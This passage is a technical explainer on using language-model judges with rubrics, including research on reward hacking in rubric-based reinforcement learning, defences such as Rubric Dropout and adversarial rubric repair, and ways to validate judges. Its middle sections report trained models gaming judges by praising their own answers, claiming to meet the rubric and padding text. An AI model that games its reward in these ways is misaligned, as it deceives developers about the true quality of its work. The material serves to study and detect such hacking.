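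Reviewers could also work without any help from the judge, but Dietz (2026) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that experts with no support make many mistakes. She also argues that correcting a model's proposals biases people towards them, so she proposes that people set the criteria and the model match responses against them. Rubric judging can already work this way, but someone still has to check the matches.

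For the random sample, a reviewer can first read the submission and record her own verdict on the criterion, then see the judge's verdict and quotation, after which she may change her mind. The record should keep her first and final verdicts. If the judge quoted a sentence she missed, she can correct her mistake. If she often gives up verdicts that later prove right, the developer will know that she defers to the judge too easily. This method takes longer than checking quotations, so it makes sense to save it for estimating how often the judge is wrong and to start with the quotation when settling an individual dispute.

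## How can a trained model raise its rubric score without doing better work?

Training a model on rubric scores changes the text that the judge has to grade. A judge that makes few mistakes on ordinary answers may make many more on answers from a model that has had thousands of chances to learn what the judge passes.

### From verdicts to a training signal

The usual training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 16, and the judge grades each one against the rubric. A program then compares each answer's score $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

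$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Suppose the model writes four patient summaries. Two score 1, and the other two fail the criterion about blinding and score 0.67, so the values of $A_i$ are +1, +1, −1 and −1. But only one of the top two states who knew which drug the patients got. The other includes the sentence "This summary explains the trial's blinding" but doesn't explain it, and the judge passed it by mistake. Training reinforces both summaries equally because they have the same $A_i$.

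Random mistakes by the judge do less harm than consistent ones. If none of 16 summaries mentions blinding and the judge wrongly passes each with a probability of 10%, there is an 81% chance that at least one gets an undeserved point. Random mistakes favour different text each time, so their effects mostly cancel out. But if the judge tends to pass summaries that sound confident about the study's design, training keeps rewarding that confidence.

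### True quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$J(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of $B$ while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays the same or falls.

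Nobody can observe true quality directly, so researchers usually grade the same answers with a stronger reference judge that plays no part in training. A high score from the training judge proves little, because that judge may be lenient. The sign of hacking is a training judge's score that keeps rising while the reference judge's score levels off or falls. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that constant leniency can't make the two scores diverge. They can diverge when a judge's errors change with the answers, and the reference judge may make such errors too. It may also miss hacking if it makes the same mistakes as the training judge, as judges often do.

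*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used tasks with known correct answers and an automatic verifier instead of a rubric. Across five training runs, the share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The verifier already accepted many wrong answers at the start, so these runs show how an exploit spreads once a model has found it.

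To study how models discover exploits, Wang and colleagues added a known bias to a judge. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on instruction-following tasks and on medical conversations from HealthBench. One judge graded each answer against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had one chosen feature. This let the researchers track the score with and without the bonus.

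The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. The table shows the training step at which this began, with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps in brackets. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Specific words | 116 (1.09) | 91 (0.91) |
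| Phrases of blessing | no hacking | 68 (1.02) |
| A set output format | 301 (0.86) | no hacking |
| Praise of its own answer | 478 (0.53) | 460 (0.57) |

Within each task, the model took longer to exploit features that were rare in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature is common in good answers, training on the task makes the model produce it more often, which makes the bonus easier to find. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on only six runs.

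Self-praise hurt HealthBench performance the most. Training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while the model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1. The models that learned to use specific words or blessings scored 44.4 and 43.2, keeping part of the gain. Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with a language model judge, gave the opposite ranking for the instruction-following runs. The self-praising model scored 10.5 and the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have wrongly picked the self-praising model.

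The bonus was large, given that Wang and colleagues counted any answer with an ordinary score above 0.5 as a success. Their experiment shows that a consistent bias can be enough to cause hacking, but it can't show how often real judges have biases that strong.

They also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs by comparing early answers with late ones. It sees the visible scores but not the bonus. The best version's estimates of when hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that read one step at a time missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

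### Satisfying a lenient judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for hacking with ordinary judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and on science questions. In each field, they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference.

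The exploitation rate, calculated every 25 steps, is the share of the training judge's newly passed criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
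| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the score it gave rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The two scores stayed close when GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge. Training a larger model didn't avoid the problem. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same 25-point rise under GPT-4o-mini on medical questions.

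The exploitation rate can exaggerate how much of a model's score is undeserved. If the verdict on a borderline criterion keeps flipping, it can count as a new pass many times, while a secure pass counts only once. As real improvements run out, these borderline cases make up more of the new passes, even if the total number of wrong passes doesn't grow. HealthBench provides a second check. Under GPT-4o-mini, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas under GPT-OSS-120B it kept nearly all of its gain to the end.

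The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, its members reached a macro-F1 of 79.4 to 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, did about as well, scoring 80.2 on medical answers and 80.1 on science answers. When it passes a criterion that the panel rejects, the panel may be wrong. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5, but the gap was smaller than its disagreement with the panel would lead one to expect.

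Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to describe and classify 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly passed a criterion. In 36.0%, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had left unstated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or merely the right topic. The proportions were similar for both training judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as the other. Both judges passed partly met criteria even though the grading prompt told them to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it.

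They also found a warning sign that requires no reference judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. If training is teaching the model to meet the rubric's criteria, those answers should become more likely. This measure tracked the panel's score closely within each run, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the measure stopped improving partway through training, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave rose almost to the end.

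A model can also raise its score by claiming to have met the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that was first trained to imitate answers a teacher model had written to satisfy the rubric, then trained on rubric scores. After 600 steps, a search for telltale words and phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers for referring to the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length. The figure was 1.7% when the first stage was instead based on a method in which the teacher gives feedback on the model's own answers. The first stage can therefore affect which exploits a model later learns.

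### Changing which criteria earn points

Many training rubrics reuse general criteria such as "well-organized". A model that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary may satisfy that criterion on every prompt, whatever the content. Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, tries to make such shortcuts less dependable by ignoring a random part of the rubric at each training step. If $m_k$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out, the reward is

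$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

All answers to a prompt in the same step share one selection of criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still grades each answer against the full rubric, so the method adds no judge calls.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps they tested them on different benchmarks, using both that judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their measure of hacking is the overclaim fraction, the share of all criteria that the training judge passes and the reference judge rejects. These are the results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

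| | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical: best reference score | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medical: average reference score, steps 400 to 600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical: overclaim fraction, steps 400 to 600 | 40.4% | 38.9% | 37.2% |
| Science: best reference score | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science: average reference score, steps 400 to 600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science: overclaim fraction, steps 400 to 600 | 37.3% | 29.8% | 29.5% |

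Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the reference score fell 16 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. Stopping ordinary training at its best checkpoint would have given a score of 67.5, ten points above the later average with dropout. A developer who can occasionally check results with a better judge should probably also stop early. On the medical task, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

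The medical gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. Nearly every result comes from a single training run, but Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout twice. Its late reference scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The largest model's 7-point gain on science is more convincing.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because either one can keep rewarding a shortcut when the other is dropped. If each is dropped independently half the time, both are absent in only a quarter of the steps. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together. This improved the reference score by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six of their main comparisons, but it did worse in the earlier pair of 4-billion-parameter medical runs.

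Selecting criteria at random is unlikely to help if the judge accepts a response's claim that it meets any given criterion, because such claims will still earn points on whichever criteria are selected. Random selection also can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

### Satisfying an incomplete rubric

A model can exploit the rubric even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers from before and after medical training that used GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge. The panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

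The panel scored each quality from 1 to 7 without using the rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. After training, the answers were 2.8 times as long.

The rubrics gave the model an incentive to write more. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the weight, while those that check correctness or forbid something made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. This is consistent with the rubrics causing the padding, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test that by changing the weights.

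The size of the reversal depends partly on the prompt for judging without the rubric, which told the panel to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer list with several mistakes. That is a sensible priority for medical advice, but it favours the original model. A neutral prompt might have produced a smaller reversal.

Another kind of incomplete rubric leaves out how its criteria depend on one another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes research on "false credit propagation", in which an answer fails a necessary first step but still earns points for later ones. For instance, a patient summary about the wrong drug could earn points for clearly explaining that drug's dose.

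*Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a defence against padding. It treats the usual rubric score as recall, the share of the desired content that an answer covers. It then measures precision, the share of the answer's content that is both necessary and correct, and uses a weighted harmonic mean of the two as the reward. With equal weights,

$$\text{reward} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

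An answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3 gets 0.45. A tighter answer with a recall of 0.7 and a precision of 0.9 gets 0.79, although it would have scored lower on the rubric alone. But the judge now has to decide what is necessary and correct, and a model could learn to exploit those decisions too.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before a model exploits them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, do this for rubrics that a language model has written. Their system, RubricArmor, repeats these steps:

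1. An attacker model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. One judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and another confirms the defect.
3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The first judge checks that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer model checks that the valid criteria remain.

In one example, the rubric checks only whether an answer names the capital of France. The attacker answers "Paris" but says the city is in Asia, and the repair adds a check on its location.

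The system stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three in a row produce no accepted revision. To test the finished rubrics, Yang, Zhang and colleagues had a judge use them to choose the better of two answers. The judge's accuracy averaged 77.1% over nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers.

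Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models on the rubrics. RubricArmor had the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including every measure that corrected for length or style. Some wins were tiny, such as 42.4% against 42.2% for one model. They acknowledge that the final results are only indirect evidence of less hacking, because the results don't show whether the training judge and a reference judge diverged during training.

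A model in training gets many more attempts than this attacker. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 12,519 prompts in each of five passes, about a million in total, so some exploits will probably survive seven rounds. A defect that the second judge doesn't recognise will also survive, because the system never tries to repair it.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), by Qin, Xie and colleagues, is a stress test for generated rubrics. Its 169 tasks are designed to elicit a conclusion the evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to explain the problem. Each task has a certificate, a hidden list of what an answer may and may not claim.

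One task requires an exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, which the evidence does not provide. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", treating a lack of trials as proof of no effect. An attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Qin and colleagues count a rubric as exploited if the attacker's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and a checking model finds that the attacker's answer violates the certificate. On 150 tasks, 11 models' rubrics were exploited 8% to 26% of the time. The rates were 36% to 98% on 45 hard tasks, chosen because at least two of three models' rubrics had already failed on them. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered three models' rates on the hard tasks from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36%, and 67% to 49%, but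 only the last drop was clearly larger than chance.

These rates depend heavily on the checking model. Qin and colleagues changed only that model, keeping the same 45 rubrics, attacks, scores and certificates, and the rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. A rate from a single checking model is therefore weak evidence of how many rubrics are exploitable.

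Rubrics that followed the certificates had no exploits in 45 tasks. This shows that better rubrics are possible, but the test favoured them because the checking model used the same certificates to identify violations. The test also involved no training. The attacker could read the rubric, while a model in training usually has to infer from many scores what earns points.

### What might happen to a quotation rule?

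None of these studies trained a model against a judge that had to quote evidence, so we can only guess at the effects of such training. *OPD Before RL* offers some indirect evidence. After training, it regraded the flagged answers with the same judge, this time telling it to give no credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone, and the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Much of the score had apparently come from such claims, and a judge that had to find the actual content might also have rejected them.

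However, the experiment provides little evidence about false fails. The other model's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the researchers regraded just 1.7% of its answers. Even if all of those had dropped to zero, its score would have fallen by no more than 0.017.

Mahmoud and colleagues' list of errors suggests where quotations could help during training. In 17.9% of their cases, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never stated, so the judge should have had nothing suitable to quote. In 32.9%, the answer was missing one part of a compound criterion, and a single quotation could hide that gap. In 21.1%, the answer was merely on the right topic, and the judge could probably have quoted something that looked relevant.

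A quotation rule would also reward sentences that are easy to quote. This could be useful, since a model might learn to write "The trial was not blinded" instead of leaving patients to work it out. But it might instead learn to add scattered sentences that echo likely criteria, without connecting them or making the rest of the answer agree with them. A program that only checks whether the quoted words appear in the answer would even accept "This summary explains the trial's blinding", which doesn't tell patients whether the trial was blinded.

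A default-fail rule would withhold points for missing content, but it could also train the model on the quotation check's mistakes. Suppose the check wrongly rejects 30% of correct quotations from tables and none from plain sentences. With three equally weighted criteria, a summary that puts one answer in a table loses an average of 0.1. Training would then push the model away from tables as strongly as it would from a real fault that lost the same number of points. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the check would become part of $B$.

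With negative criteria, a model would instead gain by avoiding quotable faults. If the judge must quote a fault before deducting points, the model may learn to mislead by omission or by the overall impression it gives, because no single sentence shows the fault. Requiring quotations also can't fix a bad rubric. In the ivermectin case, a judge could have quoted "0.0%" accurately and still given full marks to the wrong answer.

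The judging system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) avoids relying on an agent's own account. It checks each claim against the log of the agent's actions and the final state of its environment before the claim can support a verdict. A patient summary has no such record, but a judge could compare it with the original trial report.

Developers who train with a quotation rule could test it throughout training. *MetaRubric* (2026) examines "vacuous credit", which is credit a judge still gives an answer after someone has removed the required evidence. If vacuous credit becomes more common during training, the model is probably learning to exploit the judge. Developers could also remove sentences that merely restate a criterion and keep those that give the information itself. If this removal lowers scores by a larger amount as training continues, the model is probably learning to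 write for the quotation rule.

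## How should a judge be tested, and when is a rubric the wrong instrument?

Published accuracy figures, such as those from RuVerBench, are poor predictors of how well a judge will apply a new rubric to a different kind of work. A developer has to measure this by comparing the judge's verdicts with labels from people who have read the same submissions.

### A validation procedure

1. Freeze everything that affects a verdict: the rubric, the prompt, the exact model version and its settings, and the programs that check quotations or apply a default-fail rule.
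2. Collect submissions like the ones the judge will grade. If few of them fail a criterion, add more that do, since otherwise the sample will hardly test for false passes.
3. Have two people who know the subject label every criterion without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's labels. They then settle their disagreements and keep a record of them.
4. Run the judge and count its false passes and false fails separately for each criterion.
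5. Repeat the test after any change to the rubric, the judge or the kind of submission. Use fresh labels if the old ones helped to improve the prompt.

Suppose people label 300 patient summaries on three criteria, and the judge then grades them:

| Criterion | Satisfied | Wrongly failed | Not satisfied | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives the main result with its number | 270 | 5 (2%) | 30 | 3 (10%) |
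| says the trial was not blinded | 200 | 29 (14.5%) | 100 | 12 (12%) |
| is clear to a lay reader | 240 | 12 (5%) | 60 | 30 (50%) |

The judge gets 90% of the 900 verdicts right, but it passes half of the unclear summaries. Estimates from small groups are also very uncertain. Three false passes in 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 26%. For a negative criterion, the two error counts are the faults the judge missed and the faults it wrongly reported.

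### Who should write the labels?

Expert labels are expensive, so developers look for substitutes. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, compared judges' grades with experts' grades on four benchmarks: student essays, biology answers, transcripts of an agent ordering DNA, and attempts to make language models misbehave. The study measured error as the average distance between the judge's grade and the experts', as a share of the grading scale.

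One substitute was synthetic data, for which a language model wrote answers aimed at particular scores, a second model confirmed the scores, and an expert looked over the results. A program called DSPy then searched for instructions that made the judge reproduce those scores. On the real benchmarks, the new instructions increased the error in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. GPT-4o's error on essays rose from 12% of the scale to 33%. On the DNA task, four models ended up with exactly the same average error, which suggests that the new instructions made them all give the same scores.

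People without expertise may not be a good substitute either. In a small pilot, three administrative assistants graded essays and three research assistants graded biology answers. On essays, GPT-4.1's grades were slightly closer to the experts' than the assistants' were, and on biology they were at least about as close. Validation labels from these assistants would probably have been no more accurate than the judge's own grades.

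### Why one agreement figure misleads

Suppose two raters grade the same 100 cases:

| | Second rater passes | Second rater fails |
|---|---|---|
| First rater passes | 94 | 3 |
| First rater fails | 3 | 0 |

They agree on 94% of cases. But each passes 97% of the cases, so two raters deciding at random at those rates would agree on $0.97^2 + 0.03^2$, or 94.18%. Cohen's kappa is therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.9418}{1 - 0.9418} \approx -0.03$$

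The two raters never failed the same case. If the first rater is an expert and the second is the judge, the judge missed all three real failures and wrongly failed three other cases.

Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on the share of criteria that submissions satisfy. A judge that passes 95% of satisfied criteria and 10% of unsatisfied ones has a kappa of 0.85 when submissions satisfy half of the criteria, but 0.49 when they satisfy 97%, although its error rates on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria are the same in both cases.

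Lopsided data is common. In the HealthBench tests in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, a program that always predicted the most common verdict would have matched the judge on 76% to 89% of items. Developers can avoid the problem by publishing the four counts for each criterion, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### Correcting a pass rate

Once a developer knows a judge's error rates, she can correct the share of submissions it passes. Suppose the judge passes 56.1% of 1,000 new summaries on the criterion about blinding. In the validation sample, it passed 85.5% of the summaries that satisfied this criterion and 12% of those that didn't. If $p$ is the share that really satisfy it, then

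$$0.561 = 0.855p + 0.12(1 - p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the general formula:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false-pass rate}}{\text{true-pass rate} - \text{false-pass rate}} = \frac{0.561 - 0.12}{0.855 - 0.12} = 0.60$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The 60% estimate has a 95% range of about 53% to 67%, allowing for chance in both the labelled sample and the new verdicts. Grading a million more summaries would narrow this only to about 55% to 65%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample.

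The correction fails if the judge's error rates have changed since the test. Suppose the new summaries come from a model that has learned to satisfy this judge, and the judge now passes 25% of the summaries that don't meet the criterion. The true rate is then 51%, but a developer who uses the old error rates will calculate 60%.

The formula also fails when the judge can barely tell good submissions from bad ones. If the judge passes 60% of submissions that satisfy the criterion and 50% of those that don't, an error of one point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the result. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero. An impossible result is also a warning that either chance has played a part or the old error rates no longer apply. In the blinding example, an observed rate of 8% would give −5%.

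Even when it works, the formula corrects only the total. It can't identify which summaries the judge graded wrongly.

### Judges that agree with one another

All these calculations assume that the human labels are right. Sometimes the rubric doesn't determine the right label, and agreement among judges can hide this.

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, held a mock version of the Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners and 26 language model judges graded the same 15 essay answers, using the same question, model answer and official grading regulation. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the three judges that the researchers studied most closely.

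Most of this difference came from three answers to one question, so it is weak evidence that the judges were more reliable. On the ten answers to the other two questions, both groups had an alpha of 0.75. In each of the three answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the point, and the regulation doesn't explain how to grade such an answer. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them 6 to 8.

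None of the 26 judges consistently graded like the strict examiner, and 22 had average scores in or near the lenient examiners' range. Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn that choosing a judge for its agreement with a panel will tend to select the majority's reading, even if the minority's is equally legitimate. The warning is sensible, but three answers and one strict examiner are weak evidence that judges generally miss minority readings.

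The judges didn't fully adopt the majority reading either. The three main judges gave these answers nine scores in total, and five of them were 5.5, lower than any score from the lenient examiners. The judges that gave 5.5 may have settled on a middle grade that no examiner had chosen.

Whoever is responsible for the exam has to decide how much to deduct for the missing citation. A cluster of disagreements about one criterion in the record from step 3 will show where a rubric has such a gap.

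### Can someone predict the verdict without the answer?

A judge can match the labels for poor reasons. The clause-swap test on TenetBench checks for this by changing the criterion. Developers can also change or remove the other material the judge is supposed to use.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested how well a judge's verdicts can be predicted from the text of the criterion, without the question or the answer. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, which graded four models' answers to HealthBench questions. The researchers then trained a classifier on the criterion text alone, and it predicted the judge's verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%.

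Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable, because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others. HealthBench also has negative criteria that begin with wording such as "fails to advise". Most reasonable answers won't have the fault, so "not met" is a good guess. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet. Training the same classifier on human verdicts would have shown how much predictability to expect from a careful grader.

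A second test gives better evidence of a problem. Another model wrote pairs of answers to the same question, one meant to satisfy the criterion and the other to violate it. Across 493 pairs, the judge graded both answers as intended in 38%, gave both the same verdict in 44%, and reversed the intended verdicts in 18%. Random guessing would give 25%, 50% and 25%, so this judge did only moderately better. The researchers inspected the answers by hand, but some may still not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended.

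A developer can run a simple version of the first test on her own labelled sample. For each criterion, she predicts the most common human label for every answer, then checks how much more accurate the judge is than these predictions. If it is hardly more accurate, the judge adds little by reading the answers.

### What does the judge need to see?

Even a careful judge may lack the material it needs. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared judges with and without the source an answer should follow. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system answered that its retrieved passages didn't include the cost. Without the passages, the judge found nothing wrong in three runs. With them, it noticed that one passage gave a price range.

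The researchers also tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. Without the source documents, the judges' balanced accuracy was 57% to 59%, little better than guessing. With the documents, it was 78% to 80%. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it also did poorly without the documents.

More context doesn't always help, as a test on news summaries shows. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for sentences with errors, sometimes with a human-written summary of the same article as a reference:

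| What the judge saw besides the summary | Correct sentences wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 57% |
| The article | 31% | 77% |
| A reference summary | 85% | 55% |
| The article and a reference summary | 70% | 62% |

A reference summary is only one of many good summaries. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treated accurate sentences as unsupported when the reference didn't cover the same point. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer. Balanced accuracy was 65% when the judge was given only the question and answer, 85% when background facts were added, and 92% when the reference answer was added instead of those facts.

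One of their tests is also relevant to quotation rules. On 166 answers, they numbered the source's sentences and required the judge to cite one for each error it reported. False reports fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of real errors the judge found fell by only half a percentage point. The numbering alone may have helped, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of requiring citations. But it suggests that a rule about evidence can reduce unfounded criticism without making the judge miss many more real errors.

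Feedback from a judge that lacks the task's requirements can also make work worse. In a test on following instructions, models' first answers met 84% of the requirements. Answers revised using comments from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions met only 70%, while answers revised without any comments met 87%. In a smaller test, the judge saw the request with its specific requirements removed, and its comments still lowered the rate by 8 points.

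Kumar and colleagues explain their results with a theory from cybernetics, the study of control systems. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they set beforehand, so their measurements are a better guide than the theory.

### When the supplied record is incomplete

A judge may also rely too heavily on the material it receives. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with internet standards, which newer standards often replace. The judge had to identify answers that cited an out-of-date standard. It received the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, sometimes with a line from a record of replacements.

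With a correct record, four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record. The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each judge caught:

| Judge | No record | Record lists the old standard as "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
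| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The same happened when the researchers deleted a different random half, although the two halves overlapped. Even the true statement "no replacement recorded" left every judge well below its score without a record.

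It was reasonable for the judges to rely on the record, since nobody had told them it was incomplete. Relying on it also prevented false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly called 8 of 48 valid standards outdated when it had only the texts, and none when it also had the record. With the warning, all eight false alarms returned. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other.

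The study's controls are worth copying. For each outdated citation, Shah and colleagues included the same answer with an earlier date, when the citation was still correct. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 42 of the 48 outdated citations but also 43 of the 48 correct ones, so it was evidently rejecting old documents without comparing the dates.

They also counted a catch only if the judge gave the right reason. Without a record, Claude objected to 19 of the 48 answers that cited the current standard, but none of its objections was that the standard was out of date. A developer could test the patient-summary judge the same way, by pairing a summary that says both doctors and patients knew who got the drug with one that says neither did, and requiring the right reason for each verdict.

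### Qualities and facts that criteria miss

Separate criteria can miss qualities of the whole text, such as the force of an argument. Dev and colleagues found that splitting a rubric for student essays into smaller criteria increased the error for all five of their judges, by 0.2 to 4.4 points. They recommend using the whole rubric in one call by default.

Their evidence for this is weaker than their headline result suggests. Their judge reduced error by 9 to 25 points compared with baseline judges, but the baselines also used the whole rubric, with weaker models, so the reduction reflects the choice of model. On the essays, the experts had also given each text one overall grade, which favours a judge that does the same.

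The best defence of rubrics here is that they can be holistic. A developer can use a holistic rubric's overall grade to compare essays and keep separate criteria for feedback.

Facts outside the supplied text are harder for a judge to check. The usual remedy is to put the correct figures in the criterion, and the results with reference answers suggest that this works well when there is one right answer.

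That solution covers only the facts the writer anticipated. To catch an invented side effect in a summary, the judge needs the trial report and a criterion that requires every claim to agree with the report. Without the report, the judge should abstain on that criterion.

### Close rankings and borrowed rubrics

Developers often use rubric scores to decide which of two models is better. Suppose 60% of each model's summaries meet the blinding criterion, and the judge passes 85.5% of those. It also wrongly passes 12% of the first model's bad summaries and 17% of the second's, perhaps because the second model writes more confidently. The first model then scores 56.1% and the second 58.1%, even though they meet the criterion equally often.

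A two-point gap could easily be chance with 1,000 summaries from each model, and with 100,000 it would look decisive but still be wrong.

A judge that is far too strict can still rank two models correctly if it is equally strict with both. Grading both models on the same tasks also removes some of the chance variation. The developer still has to check that the judge treats both alike, and detecting small differences takes many labels. She would need about 770 labelled bad summaries from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 12% and 17%. For gaps this small, reporting a tie is usually better.

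Borrowing a rubric for a new task creates a similar problem, because the judge's error rates may not carry over. The strict wording that helped several judges on one university exam made most of them worse on another. In the test on internet standards, Gemma 4 26B, working from the texts alone, caught 29 of 33 outdated citations when the old and new titles were nearly identical, but only 2 of 15 when the titles differed. A developer who tested it only on similar titles could badly misjudge how it would do on contracts, where an amendment may look nothing like the original.

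Reusing a rubric is still worthwhile, because it lets teams compare their results and because a rubric that others have corrected is often a better starting point than a new one. But a team that reuses a rubric needs to measure the judge's error rates again. Even 30 submissions that don't satisfy a criterion should be enough to reveal a jump in the false-pass rate from 10% to 50%.

### Decisions about people

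In most of the cases so far, a developer can tolerate some wrong verdicts if the totals are about right, but a person wrongly failed on an exam or rejected for a job can't. If a judge wrongly fails 50 of every 1,000 qualified candidates, correcting the overall pass rate doesn't change the verdict for any of them.

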